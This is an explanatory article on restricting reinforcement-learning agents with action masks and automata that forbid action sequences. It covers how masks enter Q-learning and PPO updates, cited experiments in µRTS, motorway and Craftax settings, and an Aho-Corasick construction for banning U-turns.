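# Constraining reinforcement learning exploration with action masks and forbidden action sequences

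## Why a learning agent's actions are restricted, and the concepts needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and gradually shifts towards actions that earn higher rewards. Suppose a wheeled robot is learning to cross a room this way. Its designers may subtract a point for every collision, but the penalty has no effect until a collision happens, so the robot has to drive into walls to learn to avoid them. In a simulator, these collisions use only computing time, but on a real machine they break parts and can hurt someone nearby.

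Designers therefore often limit what the agent may try while it is still learning. One common tool is the action mask, a list, recomputed at every step, of the actions the agent may take now; every other action gets probability zero. Another is the forbidden sequence, a string of consecutive actions that the agent may not complete. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, gives the example of a wheeled robot whose faulty motor drive makes it more likely to break down if it makes two or more right turns in succession. A single right turn is harmless, so the operators forbid only a right turn that immediately follows another. Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, give the same rule for a warehouse with one-way lanes, where two right turns in a row make a U-turn.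 They also mention household scheduling, where the dryer cannot run before the washer.

### The model of a task

Most of the theory describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as five elements:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R(s, a, s')$ the reward for that step, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

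Chen's test case is small enough to check by hand. It is a grid of 16 squares:

```
 0   1   2   3
 4   5   6   7
 8   9  10  11
12  13  14  15
```

The robot starts at square 0 and has to reach square 15. It has four actions (up, right, down and left). Each action always moves it to the neighbouring square in that direction, except that a move into the border leaves it in place. The state is the number of the robot's current square. The 15 squares other than the goal, with four actions each, make 60 state-action pairs. Of these, 14 are moves into the border, so a robot that tries every pair once will hit the border 14 times.

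A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, usually a probability distribution $\pi(a \mid s)$ over the actions in each state. The behaviour policy is the one the agent follows during learning, including when it explores, and it can differ from the policy the agent ends up with.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

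$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that discounting alone gives the agent a mild preference for shorter routes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy from then on:

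$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

If the agent knew $Q^*$, the Q-values of the best policy, it could act optimally by taking the action with the largest value in each state. Ding notes that for MDPs with finitely many states and actions, at least one best policy is deterministic and depends only on the present state. When action sequences are banned, the present state is no longer enough to choose an action, because whether the robot may turn now depends on what it just did.

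### How the agent learns

Q-learning estimates $Q^*$ from experience, without a model of the environment. After each step the agent corrects one entry in its table of estimates:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t, a_t) + \alpha \left( r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a) - Q(s_t, a_t) \right)$$

The update moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ (the step size) of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Suppose that every estimate starts at 0, that a move into the border gives a reward of −1, and that $\alpha = 0.5$. The robot at square 0 tries "up", stays where it is, and its estimate for that move drops to −0.5. A second collision lowers it to −0.75 and a third to −0.875, so the robot needs repeated collisions to approach the correct value. For tasks with too many states for a table, a deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network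 instead and trains it towards the same target.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never find out that another was better. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the action it currently rates highest with probability $1 - \epsilon$ and otherwise picks one at random from the full set:

$$\pi_b(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1 - \epsilon + \epsilon / |\mathcal{A}| & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest estimate} \\ \epsilon / |\mathcal{A}| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

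With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and four actions, an epsilon-greedy agent picks each of the three lower-rated actions 2.5 per cent of the time, however bad the action looks. This is a problem for a robot. In a two-action comparison in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent picks the worse action 5 per cent of the time whether the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. Boltzmann exploration, which weights actions by the exponential of their estimates, does better, picking the worse action 45 per cent of the time in the first case and almost never in the second. But it can still pick the worse action, and it avoids bad actions reliably only once the agent has good estimates, which a robot gets by colliding. Shrinking $\epsilon$ over time has the same weakness, because the agent explores most at the start, when it knows least about which actions are bad.

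Policy gradient methods skip the table and adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters $\theta$, typically the weights of a neural network, and the agent moves them in the direction that raises its expected return $J(\theta)$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s, a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi_\theta}(s, a) \right]$$

Each update shifts probability towards actions that led to high returns and away from the rest. Many methods replace the Q-value with the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average value of the state under the current policy. Ding shows that this makes the gradient estimates less noisy without changing the expected gradient. Methods that learn a value estimate alongside the policy are called actor-critic methods.

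Restricting an agent's actions affects Q-learning and the policy gradient differently. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions that any policy selected, including a human demonstrator's. The basic policy gradient is on-policy, so the actions in its data must come from the policy it is updating. A mask that changes which actions the agent takes changes the data for both methods, but for the policy gradient it also changes which policy the formula applies to.

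### What a ban does to the convergence guarantee

For Q-learning with a table there is a proof that the estimates reach the right values. Ding states it for a finite MDP with discounting and bounded rewards. The agent has to visit every state-action pair infinitely often, and the step sizes it uses at each pair have to satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions:

$$\sum_{t} \alpha_t(s, a) = \infty, \qquad \sum_{t} \alpha_t^2(s, a) < \infty$$

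The step sizes must have a large enough sum to correct any bad starting estimate, but shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on at successive visits to a state-action pair meet both conditions. The convergence guarantee applies only when the Q-values are stored in a table, and Q-learning may diverge when a neural network approximates them.

Banning actions conflicts with the visiting condition. The agent updates a pair only when it visits that pair, so, as *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) notes, the pair's step sizes can have an infinite sum only if the agent visits it infinitely often. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) considers the extreme case of a pair that the agent can never reach. The sum is then empty, so no choice of step sizes can make it infinite. If a designer forbids "right"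 in square 5 for the whole of training, the estimate for that move stays at its initial value. This can also distort other estimates, because the update for a move into square 5 uses the maximum of all the estimates there, including the one that was never updated.

Learning under a ban can still converge. *Lecture Notes on Partially Known MDPs* (2021) sets up Q-learning with a separate list of available actions for each state, takes the maximum over that list only, and requires the convergence conditions only for the actions on it. Under a fixed ban, the agent is therefore solving a smaller MDP, and the convergence theorem applies to it. The agent finds the constrained optimum, the best policy among those that obey the ban. This may be worse than the unconstrained optimum, the best policy when no action is forbidden.

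A rule can also block more than its author intended. One of Chen's examples allows the robot to move right only immediately after two moves up. The robot can't reach the lower two rows of a four-row grid by moving up twice, so it can never move right there. The rule therefore loses coverage, the property that every action can be tried in every non-goal state through some permitted sequence. The agent can also miss state-action pairs because it gets stuck. In the setting of *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, an episode restarts only when the agent reaches a terminal state, so an agent trapped in a group of states visits everything outside it only finitely many times. A badly chosen ban could plausibly create such a trap by removing the exits.

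### Distinctions between kinds of restriction

An invalid action is one that the agent cannot execute, such as a robot putting down an object when it isn't carrying one. An unsafe action is one that the agent can execute but that does harm, such as driving forward with a wall just ahead. Blocking an invalid action takes nothing away from the agent, since no policy could have used it, but blocking an unsafe action removes a real option and relies on someone having correctly judged it unsafe. Chen's grid has no invalid actions, because every action has a defined outcome in every square. Even a move into the border is legal and leaves the agent where it is.

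#### Blocking and penalising

Blocking removes an action before the agent chooses. Penalising leaves the action available but discourages it with a negative reward or an extra loss. Under the penalty of 1, the robot at square 0 hits the border, lowers its estimate for "up", and then (with $\epsilon = 0.1$) still hits the border in at least 2.5 per cent of its visits to that square. A block prevents the robot from ever hitting the border, but the robot also learns nothing about it, so its estimate for "up" is still 0 when somebody removes the block.

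Blocking and penalties can be used together. Raman and colleagues use a supervisor, a mechanism that tracks the actions taken so far and disables any that would complete a forbidden sequence. The policy chooses among the remaining actions. For rules about the states that the robot passes through, they use "barrier rewards", which are penalties for state sequences that break the rule. They also allow for events that no supervisor can block, such as a robot breaking down.

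#### The present state and past actions

The rule "never move up in the top row" depends only on the robot's current state. It forbids moving up every time the robot is in square 1, so the agent never experiences the pair (1, up). The rule "never move right twice in a row" depends on past actions. A robot that reached square 1 by moving right from square 0 may not move right again, but one that moved up from square 5 may. Chen calls the first kind of restriction static action pruning and the second dynamic action pruning, and argues that dynamic pruning harms learning less because an action forbidden on one visit to a state can be allowed on the next. This is not guaranteed, as the rule about two moves up shows.

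A policy whose only input is the number of the square cannot tell the two arrivals apart, so the agent or its supervisor needs some record of recent actions. The usual record is an automaton, a finite set of memory states with a rule for moving between them as each action is taken. The ban on two right moves needs only two memory states, one for when the last move was "right" and one for when it was not.

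#### During training and afterwards

Some restrictions apply only during training. The faulty motor drive may be repaired, or a teacher may want to narrow a learner's choices for a while. For such cases, Chen asks whether an agent that obeys a rule throughout learning can still find the unconstrained optimum. Raman and colleagues want the finished policy to obey the rule as well, which makes sense when the restriction still applies after training, as with a one-way lane.

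Whether a training run counts as a success can depend on whether the ban ends with training or stays in place. Suppose a robot starts at square 12, in the bottom left corner, with a reward that favours short routes. Without constraints, its best route is to move right three times. If consecutive right moves are banned, it must make another move between each pair of right moves, so the shortest permitted route takes five moves. An agent that has learned only this route wastes two moves every time it starts from square 12 if the ban ends with training. If the ban stays, the operators cannot let an agent that has learned the three-move route follow its policy.

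## How an action mask enters the learning update

An action mask restricts which actions the agent can pick, but the learning update uses its own probabilities or Q-values. If those ignore the mask, the agent may improve a policy other than the one it follows.

### One masked step

Take a robot with three commands (forward, left and right) and a wall just ahead. The robot observes the state, and a function written by its designers computes the mask, which here allows left and right but not forward. The policy network turns the same state into one unnormalised score per action, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits $l_1, l_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

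$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

To apply the mask, the program overwrites the logit of every forbidden action with a very large negative number $M$, such as −100,000,000, and only then computes the softmax. Since $e^M$ is practically zero, the forbidden action drops out, and the agent samples from the rest. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the numbers are:

| | Forward | Left | Right |
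|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability without the mask | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Logit after masking | −100,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability with the mask | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Left is about 2.7 times as likely as right in both cases, so the mask doesn't change the relative probabilities of the allowed actions. A program can also compute the ordinary softmax first, then set the forbidden probabilities to zero and rescale the others. Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* that the two methods give the same distribution.

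Both methods need at least one allowed action in every state. If the mask forbids all three commands, all three logits equal $M$, the softmax gives each a probability of one third, and the robot picks a forbidden action at random. Hou and colleagues suggest adding a "do nothing" action that is always legal. This suits a strategy game, but a robot that is already moving may need a braking command instead.

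### Why the result is still a policy gradient

Agents for StarCraft II and Dota 2 already used masks before *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explained why the method is sound. The paper addresses the concern that the policy gradient formula assumes the policy being updated chose the actions, while the mask comes from outside the policy network.

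One approach treats the mask as part of the policy. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with the constant $M$. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy $\pi'$ is differentiable in the network's parameters, which is all the policy gradient theorem requires of it. The agent samples from $\pi'$ and updates with the gradient of $\log \pi'$, so the update uses the same policy that generated the data.

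The derivative of a constant is zero, which is why a masked logit gets no gradient. For an action $a$ that the agent took, the derivatives are:

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi'(a \mid s)}{\partial l_i} = \begin{cases} 1 - \pi'(a_i \mid s) & \text{if } a_i = a \\ -\pi'(a_i \mid s) & \text{if } a_i \text{ is another allowed action} \\ 0 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is masked} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the robot turns left and earns a return of 1. The gradient on the three logits (forward, left, right) is then (0, 0.27, −0.27), so the update raises left, lowers right by the same amount and leaves forward unchanged. If the program samples with the mask but differentiates the unmasked probabilities, the gradient is (−0.67, 0.76, −0.09), and most of the decrease falls on forward, an action the robot could not have taken. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking.

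The proof applies only to the masked policy. In the example, forward still has the highest logit, so without the mask the robot drives at the wall two times in three. The forward logit can also change even though its gradient is zero, because the network computes all its logits from shared weights, and updates to the other actions change those weights. A masked logit can therefore drift in either direction, with no feedback to correct it.

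### Why PPO has to store the mask

Most masking experiments with policy gradients use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO collects a batch of experience, then goes over it several times, and on each pass it compares the current probability of every recorded action with the probability at the time of the action:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1 - c, 1 + c)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

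Here $A_t$ is the action's advantage, and $c$, often 0.1 or 0.2, limits how far one batch can move the policy. The gradient for that action becomes zero once the ratio $\rho_t$ is more than $c$ from 1 in the direction the advantage favours.

The robot turned left with a masked probability of 0.73. If the program recomputes this probability from the same network but omits the mask, it gets 0.24, so the ratio is 0.33 before the network has changed. With $c = 0.2$, this is far below the lower limit of 0.8. Clipping therefore removes the correction if the left turn went badly, because a ratio this low normally means that training has already made the action much less likely. The update still goes through if the turn went well, so the robot would learn only from its good left turns.

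When the mask is applied to both probabilities, the ratio starts at 1, as it should. The agent therefore has to save each step's mask along with the observation, the action and the old probability. Recomputing the mask later from the observation is risky, because the observation may not contain everything the mask depended on. For example, if two right moves in a row are banned, the same square can have different masks depending on the previous move.

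SB3-Contrib's *Maskable PPO*, the documentation of a masked version of PPO for the Stable-Baselines3 software library, describes this kind of implementation. The function that re-evaluates recorded actions takes their masks as an input and returns the actions' log-probabilities and the entropy of the distribution, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. PPO often adds an entropy bonus to keep the agent exploring. This bonus should also use the masked distribution, since otherwise it would reward the network for adjusting the probabilities of forbidden actions. The function that estimates a state's value takes no mask because it produces one number per state, not one per action.

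### The mask in the Q-learning target

Q-learning has no action probabilities to correct, but it uses Q-values in two places, and the mask belongs in both. When the agent acts, it picks the allowed action with the highest estimate, and its random exploratory moves also come from the allowed list. When it updates, it takes the maximum only over the actions allowed in the next state, $\mathcal{A}(s_{t+1})$, so the target becomes:

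$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(s_{t+1})} Q(s_{t+1}, a)$$

In code, this means setting the estimates of forbidden actions to minus infinity before taking the maximum. A deep Q-network learns from stored transitions, so it needs the next state's mask for each transition, either saved with it or recomputed from it.

Leaving the mask out of the maximum causes an error that more training does not remove. On the 16-square grid, suppose every move gives a reward of −1, $\gamma = 0.9$, all estimates start at 0, and a mask forbids "down" along the bottom row. The robot is at square 12, three moves from the goal, so the true value of moving right is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. Moving right takes it to square 13, where the estimate for "down" is still 0 because the mask has kept the robot from trying it. The estimates for the allowed moves there are all negative, so the unmasked maximum is 0 and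 the target stays at −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1 however long the robot trains.

This error can also change what the robot does. If it moves left from square 12, it hits the border and stays in square 12, where the untried "down" also has an estimate of 0. The target for this move is therefore −1, the same as for moving right, so the robot has no reason to prefer moving right. When the mask is applied to the maximum, moving right is worth −2.71 and hitting the border −3.44. The error occurs only when the starting estimate is higher than the estimates of the allowed actions. If the allowed actions had positive estimates, the maximum would be one of those instead of the 0.

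#### Masking only when the agent acts

A different mistake is to learn ordinary Q-values, including those of forbidden actions, and apply the mask only when choosing actions from the finished table. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, call this safe policy extraction and give a counterexample. An agent at a fork can take an upper or a lower route. The upper route gives a return of 3 through an unsafe state, or 1 through its safe branch. The lower route is safe and gives a return of 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the upper route at 3, so the agent takes it, but the mask then blocks the unsafe move and the agent gets only 1. With the mask in the update, the upper route's value at the fork is 1, so the agent takes the lower route.

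They then added up to ten tempting but unsafe branches to this problem and compared the masked update with ordinary Q-learning with a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. The masked update needed 25 per cent fewer samples with one branch and up to 90 per cent fewer with ten. The penalised agent had to enter each unsafe branch before it could learn to avoid it.

Their larger test concerned lane changes on a simulated motorway. The agent could keep its lane, move left or move right, and had to avoid unsafe changes, keep right when there was room and make at most two lane changes in ten seconds. All the methods learned from the same 500,000 transitions, collected by a random policy. Over ten training runs, only the network with the masked target met all the constraints at every step, and it also kept the car close to the desired speed. The network with the mask applied only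 at action selection never changed lanes in any run. Because the data came from a fixed batch, this experiment tests the mask in the learning target and not its effect on exploration.

Kalweit and colleagues also trained the masked network on about 20,000 transitions from recordings of German motorways. With 20 to 40 vehicles on the simulated road, it drove as well as the network trained in simulation, though the gap between them grew at 50 vehicles and above. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) uses the same masked update for an agent that imitates an expert, and applies the mask again when extracting the final policy. The second mask is still needed because the estimates for forbidden actions remain in the table, and one of them may be the largest.

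### Huang and Ontañón's experiments

Much of the evidence for masking in policy gradient methods comes from Huang and Ontañón's experiments in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which a player commands units on a square map. The agent had one base and one worker, and it received a reward of 1 for each resource it harvested and another 1 for bringing that resource to the base. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps.

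The difficulty is the size of the action space. An action has eight components: the unit to command, the type of action, the unit to attack and five parameters such as direction. On a map with $n$ squares, Huang and Ontañón count $9216\,n^2$ combinations, or about 2.4 million on a 4×4 map and 3.1 billion on a 24×24 map. The network chooses each component separately, so it needs only $2n + 36$ logits, or 1,188 on the largest map. But most choices are still invalid. Usually only the base and the worker can take commands, so a randomly chosen square contains one of them 12.5 per cent of the time on the smallest map and about 0.35 per cent on the largest.

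They trained PPO agents for 500,000 steps on four map sizes, with four random seeds each, and compared four treatments of invalid actions:

- A penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action, with no mask.
- A mask on the choice of unit and the choice of target, used in both sampling and the update. The other components had no mask, so some invalid actions remained possible.
- Naive masking, with the same mask in sampling but not in the gradient.
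- The second treatment again, but with the mask removed for evaluation.

The average return over the last ten episodes was as follows, with the penalty of 0.01 standing for the penalised agents because it did best or tied for best on every map:

| Map | Penalty of 0.01 | Mask | Naive masking | Mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 59.61 | 33.53 |
| 10×10 | 0.50 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 25.93 |
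| 16×16 | 1.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 17.32 |
| 24×24 | 0.50 | 40.00 | 38.50 | 17.37 |

The masked agents reached a return of 40 on every map, using 8.7 per cent of the training steps on the smallest map, about 11 per cent on the two middle ones and 18.4 per cent on the largest. Huang and Ontañón describe this share as roughly constant at 12 per cent, which is the average, but the largest map took about twice as many steps as the smallest. That increase is modest given that the action space grew more than a thousandfold.

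No penalised agent averaged more than 1 on any map larger than 4×4. The agents had trouble finding any reward at all. On the 10×10 map, the masked agents got their first reward after 0.05 per cent of training, or about 250 steps, while the penalised agents took between 1.57 and 3.43 per cent, or roughly 8,000 to 17,000 steps. (The paper's text gives 3.43 per cent for the penalty of 0.01, but in its table of results that figure belongs to the penalty of 1, and the figure for 0.01 is 1.57.)

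On the 4×4 map, the return also fell as the penalty grew, from 40 with a penalty of 0.01 to 30 with 0.1 and 0 with 1. The agents with the largest penalty made almost no invalid moves on that map, but they collected nothing, which Huang and Ontañón attributed to the penalty discouraging exploration. Without any penalty, the agents on the 24×24 map spent about 198 of the 200 steps trying to command squares that held no valid unit.

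Naive masking did surprisingly well. On the 4×4 map, agents trained this way even learned to cross to the other side and harvest the resources there. But on the 24×24 map they took 49 per cent of the training steps to reach a return of 40, compared with 18 per cent when the mask was also applied in the gradient. Their policies also changed far more between updates, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. Huang and Ontañón warn that such large changes could hurt performance on harder tasks.

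Agents trained with the mask kept part of their skill after it was removed. Their return fell from 40 to about 34 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. On the 24×24 map, they spent 150 of the 200 steps choosing a square without a valid unit. On the larger maps, they still earned a far higher return than any penalised agent.

All these results concern invalid actions, so they show how much time a correct mask saves, but not what happens when a mask forbids an action that the best policy would take.

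### Later comparisons

Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, moved from harvesting to the full game, in which the agent also builds units and fights an opponent. The mask for a composite action has to depend on the unit, because a base and a worker can do different things. In one of their two designs, the agent first picks a unit under a mask over the squares, then receives a second mask from the game over the action types and parameters available to that unit. A mask that covered action types but not their parameters had little effect on the win rate, but the full mask improved it considerably. These win rates come from the best of four training runs for each version, so they are a weak basis for estimating the size of the gain. Their strongest agent, which used the full mask, won 91 per cent of its games after 63 hours of training on one machine.

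#### Which PPO probabilities to mask

Hou and colleagues returned to the harvesting task and the same four map sizes, and asked which of the two probabilities in the PPO ratio should include the mask. All three of their versions sample from the masked policy. The last column gives the ratio for the robot's left turn before any update:

| Version | New probability | Old probability | Starting ratio |
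|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | masked | masked | 0.73 / 0.73 = 1 |
| Off-policy | unmasked | masked | 0.24 / 0.73 = 0.33 |
| Naive | unmasked | unmasked | 0.24 / 0.24 = 1 |

The off-policy version is still PPO, not Q-learning. It deliberately uses the mismatched ratio that arises by accident when a program omits the mask from the update. The aim is to train the unmasked policy on data from the masked one, so that the agent can eventually do without the mask. While the unmasked policy still gives forbidden actions a lot of probability, the ratio for allowed actions is low. Reinforcing successful actions raises the ratio, which moves probability from the forbidden actions to the allowed ones. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found that the masked and unmasked policies started far apart and grew closer during training.

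They also defend the naive version. If $I(s)$ is the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to the allowed actions, then $\log \pi = \log \pi' + \log I$ for any allowed action, and the naive gradient is the masked gradient plus an extra term:

$$g_{\text{naive}} = g_{\text{mask}} + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \nabla_\theta \log I(s_t)\right]$$

When the advantage is positive, the extra term raises the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to the allowed actions. Hou and colleagues conclude that naive masking improves the masked and unmasked policies together. However, the term lowers that probability when the advantage is negative. Exact advantages average zero over the actions that the masked policy takes, so with exact advantages the term would cancel out on average. The derivation shows that naive masking is less wrong than it looked, but not that the unmasked policy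 will improve.

In experiments with a million training steps and four seeds, the on-policy version learned fastest, reaching a return of 40 after 3 to 7 per cent of training. But its returns were unstable and averaged 34, against almost 40 for the naive and off-policy versions. Without the mask, the on-policy version worked slightly on the 4×4 map and earned nothing on the others, the naive version kept a return of about 30, and the off-policy version did best. Hou and colleagues recommend the off-policy version for most tasks and the naive version for complex tasks. The naive version had the highest return on the 24×24 map, at 37.2.

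These findings fit poorly with the earlier ones. Huang and Ontañón's masked agents consistently scored 40 and still scored at least 17 without the mask, in what Hou and colleagues describe as the same environment set-up. Agents trained with the penalty of 0.01, which had failed on the 10×10 map, now scored more than 30 there. Longer training may explain part of the difference. Each study used four seeds, so the ranking of the three PPO versions and the map size at which penalties stop working are far from settled.

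#### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (Ali, Tirel and Hashim, 2025) applies masks to factory scheduling, using variants of PPO and the deep Q-network. The mask removes assignments that would break capacity, resource or task-order rules. In one design, each workstation has its own agent, and the system checks feasibility one agent at a time, because choices that are feasible separately may not be feasible together. In simulation, the system reached the optimal schedule much faster than a comparable method based on a mathematical model of the factory. That comparison covers the whole system, so it does not isolate the mask's contribution.

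Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, isolate the effect of masking more cleanly. They trained PPO with and without masks on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, and on a corridor task with 11 actions from the dungeon game MiniHack. The masks block actions that are impossible in the current state and catastrophic ones, such as walking into lava. On Craftax, the mask raised the average return from 26.9 to 30.4 with a simple network, from 36.7 to 38.3 with a recurrent network and from 43.9 to 45.6 with a larger hybrid network. On an easier version of the game, the differences were small, and the hybrid network did slightly better without the mask. In the corridor, the recurrent network reached the full return after 16 per cent of training with the mask and 29 per cent without it.

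These gains are much smaller than those in µRTS, where the agent chooses among billions of action combinations. Craftax has only 43 actions, so an unmasked agent can find valid ones by chance. Training without a mask is still slower, because it can make an action unlikely before the agent reaches the states where that action is useful.

Removing the mask after training sharply reduced the return, to −0.9 on Craftax for all three networks and from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3 in the corridor. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this to the zero gradient on masked logits, which leaves the network with no training signal to separate states where an action is valid from states where it isn't. Its internal representations of the two kinds of state stay highly correlated, at around 0.8 or more.

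Zabounidis and colleagues keep the mask during training but also train the network to predict it from the observation, so that the predicted mask can replace the true one afterwards. The best version focuses this extra training on the actions for which a wrong prediction would change the policy most. On Craftax, the hybrid network scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with the predicted one, close to the 43.9 of an agent trained without any mask. They report that the predictions were 99 per cent accurate. That is good enough in a game where most invalid actions only waste a turn, but for a robot next to a wall, a single wrong entry in the mask can cause a collision.

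## Forbidding sequences of actions with an automaton

In most of the experiments so far, a program could compute the mask from the current state of the game or the road. A ban on two right turns in a row also depends on the previous action, and adding the robot's heading to the state doesn't remove this dependence. The simulated robot in Raman and colleagues' paper moves on a grid with the commands forward (f), backward (b), left (l) and right (r). Forward and backward move it one cell and leave its heading unchanged. A turn rotates it by 90 degrees and also moves it one cell in the new direction. Suppose this robot has just entered a cell from the west and now faces east. Three commands could have brought it there:

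| Heading before | Command | Turns it may make next if U-turns are banned |
|---|---|---|
| North | right | left |
| South | left | right |
| East | forward | left or right |

The robot ends up in the same position with the same heading each time, so a mask computed only from this state either allows a second right turn or blocks a right turn that is legal for a robot that turned left or drove straight.

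A designer can still enforce such a rule with a mask that depends only on position, but the mask has to forbid much more than the rule does. To ban two consecutive moves right on the 16-square grid, for example, it must forbid "right" in at least one of any two neighbouring squares in a row, so it can permit the move in at most two of the row's four squares. The rule allows the robot to move right from any square if its previous move was different.

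### An automaton for the ban on U-turns

The missing information is the last action, and an automaton can supply it. To forbid the strings ll and rr, the automaton needs three live memory states (N, L and R) and a violation state V:

| Memory state | Last action | Next state after l | After r | After f or b | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | not a turn, or none yet | L | R | N | l, r, f, b |
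| L | left turn | V | R | N | r, f, b |
| R | right turn | L | V | N | l, f, b |
| V | second turn the same way | V | V | V | – |

The automaton starts each episode in N and makes one transition per action. Before each action, the program looks up which actions lead to V and masks them. If the robot drives l, r, f, r, the memory state goes from N to L, R, N and then R, and the mask then removes r. The automaton never enters V, which exists only to define the mask.

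Designers have to decide which actions reset the memory. Driving forward resets it here, so the robot may turn left, drive one cell and turn left again, which also reverses its direction. Adding lfl and rfr to the list of forbidden sequences would prevent this wider U-turn. Raman and colleagues' robot can also pick up and drop items. These actions leave the memory state unchanged, so a left turn, a pick-up and another left turn still count as a U-turn.

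Some rules need more memory than any finite automaton has. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describe a factory buffer from which a machine can take a part only if another machine has put one there. A program that enforces this rule has to count the parts in the buffer, and the count can grow without limit if the buffer has no size limit. If the buffer holds at most one part, two states are enough, one for "empty" and one for "full".

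### Building the automaton from a list

A designer can draw the automaton for two short strings by hand, but a longer list needs a program. Raman and colleagues' construction starts with an automaton for the unsafe strings and adds a transition back to the start state wherever a memory state has none for some action.

The obvious input for ll and rr is a tree with two branches, one that spells ll and one that spells rr. This input makes the construction fail. The tree has no transition for r after l, so the construction sends that action back to the start. If the robot now drives l, r, r, the memory states are:

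| Action | Tree with transitions back to the start | Correct automaton |
|---|---|---|
| l | L | L |
| r | N | R |
| r | R | V |

The two right turns make a U-turn, but the automaton built from the tree allows them. After l, the first r rules out ll but could also be the start of rr, and the automaton discards that start when it returns to N. A test with only ll and rr would not reveal the fault, because the automaton blocks both at the start of an episode. The automaton can miss a forbidden string but cannot block a legal action, because its memory state always corresponds to actions that the robot took last.

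Raman and colleagues include lrr in their list of unsafe strings and assume an input automaton that accepts every unsafe string, including those that begin with harmless actions. Such an automaton already contains the transition from L to R, so their construction works, but the designer has to handle the overlaps beforehand.

#### The repair

Aho and Corasick (1975) solved the same problem in *Efficient String Matching* for a library search program that had to find many keywords in one pass through a text. Their example uses the keywords "he", "she", "his" and "hers". When the program reads "ushers", it matches "she" and then reaches an r, which can't extend that match. It moves to the state for "he" and continues from there to "her" and "hers". If it went back to the start, it would miss "hers" because it has already read the first two letters.

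This jump is a failure link. It leads from each state to the longest proper ending of that state's string that is also the beginning of a keyword. If $q$ is a memory state, $a$ the next action and $f(q)$ the state at the end of the failure link, the transitions are:

$$\delta(q, a) = \begin{cases} qa & \text{if the tree contains the string } qa \\ \delta(f(q), a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

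At the start state, which has no failure link, an action without a branch leaves the automaton there. The program fills in the transitions level by level, beginning with the shortest strings, so it has always computed $\delta(f(q), a)$ before using it. In the tree for ll and rr, the failure link from L leads to the start, and r leads from there to R, so the transition from L on r also goes to R. For a fixed set of actions, the work grows in proportion to the total length of the strings.

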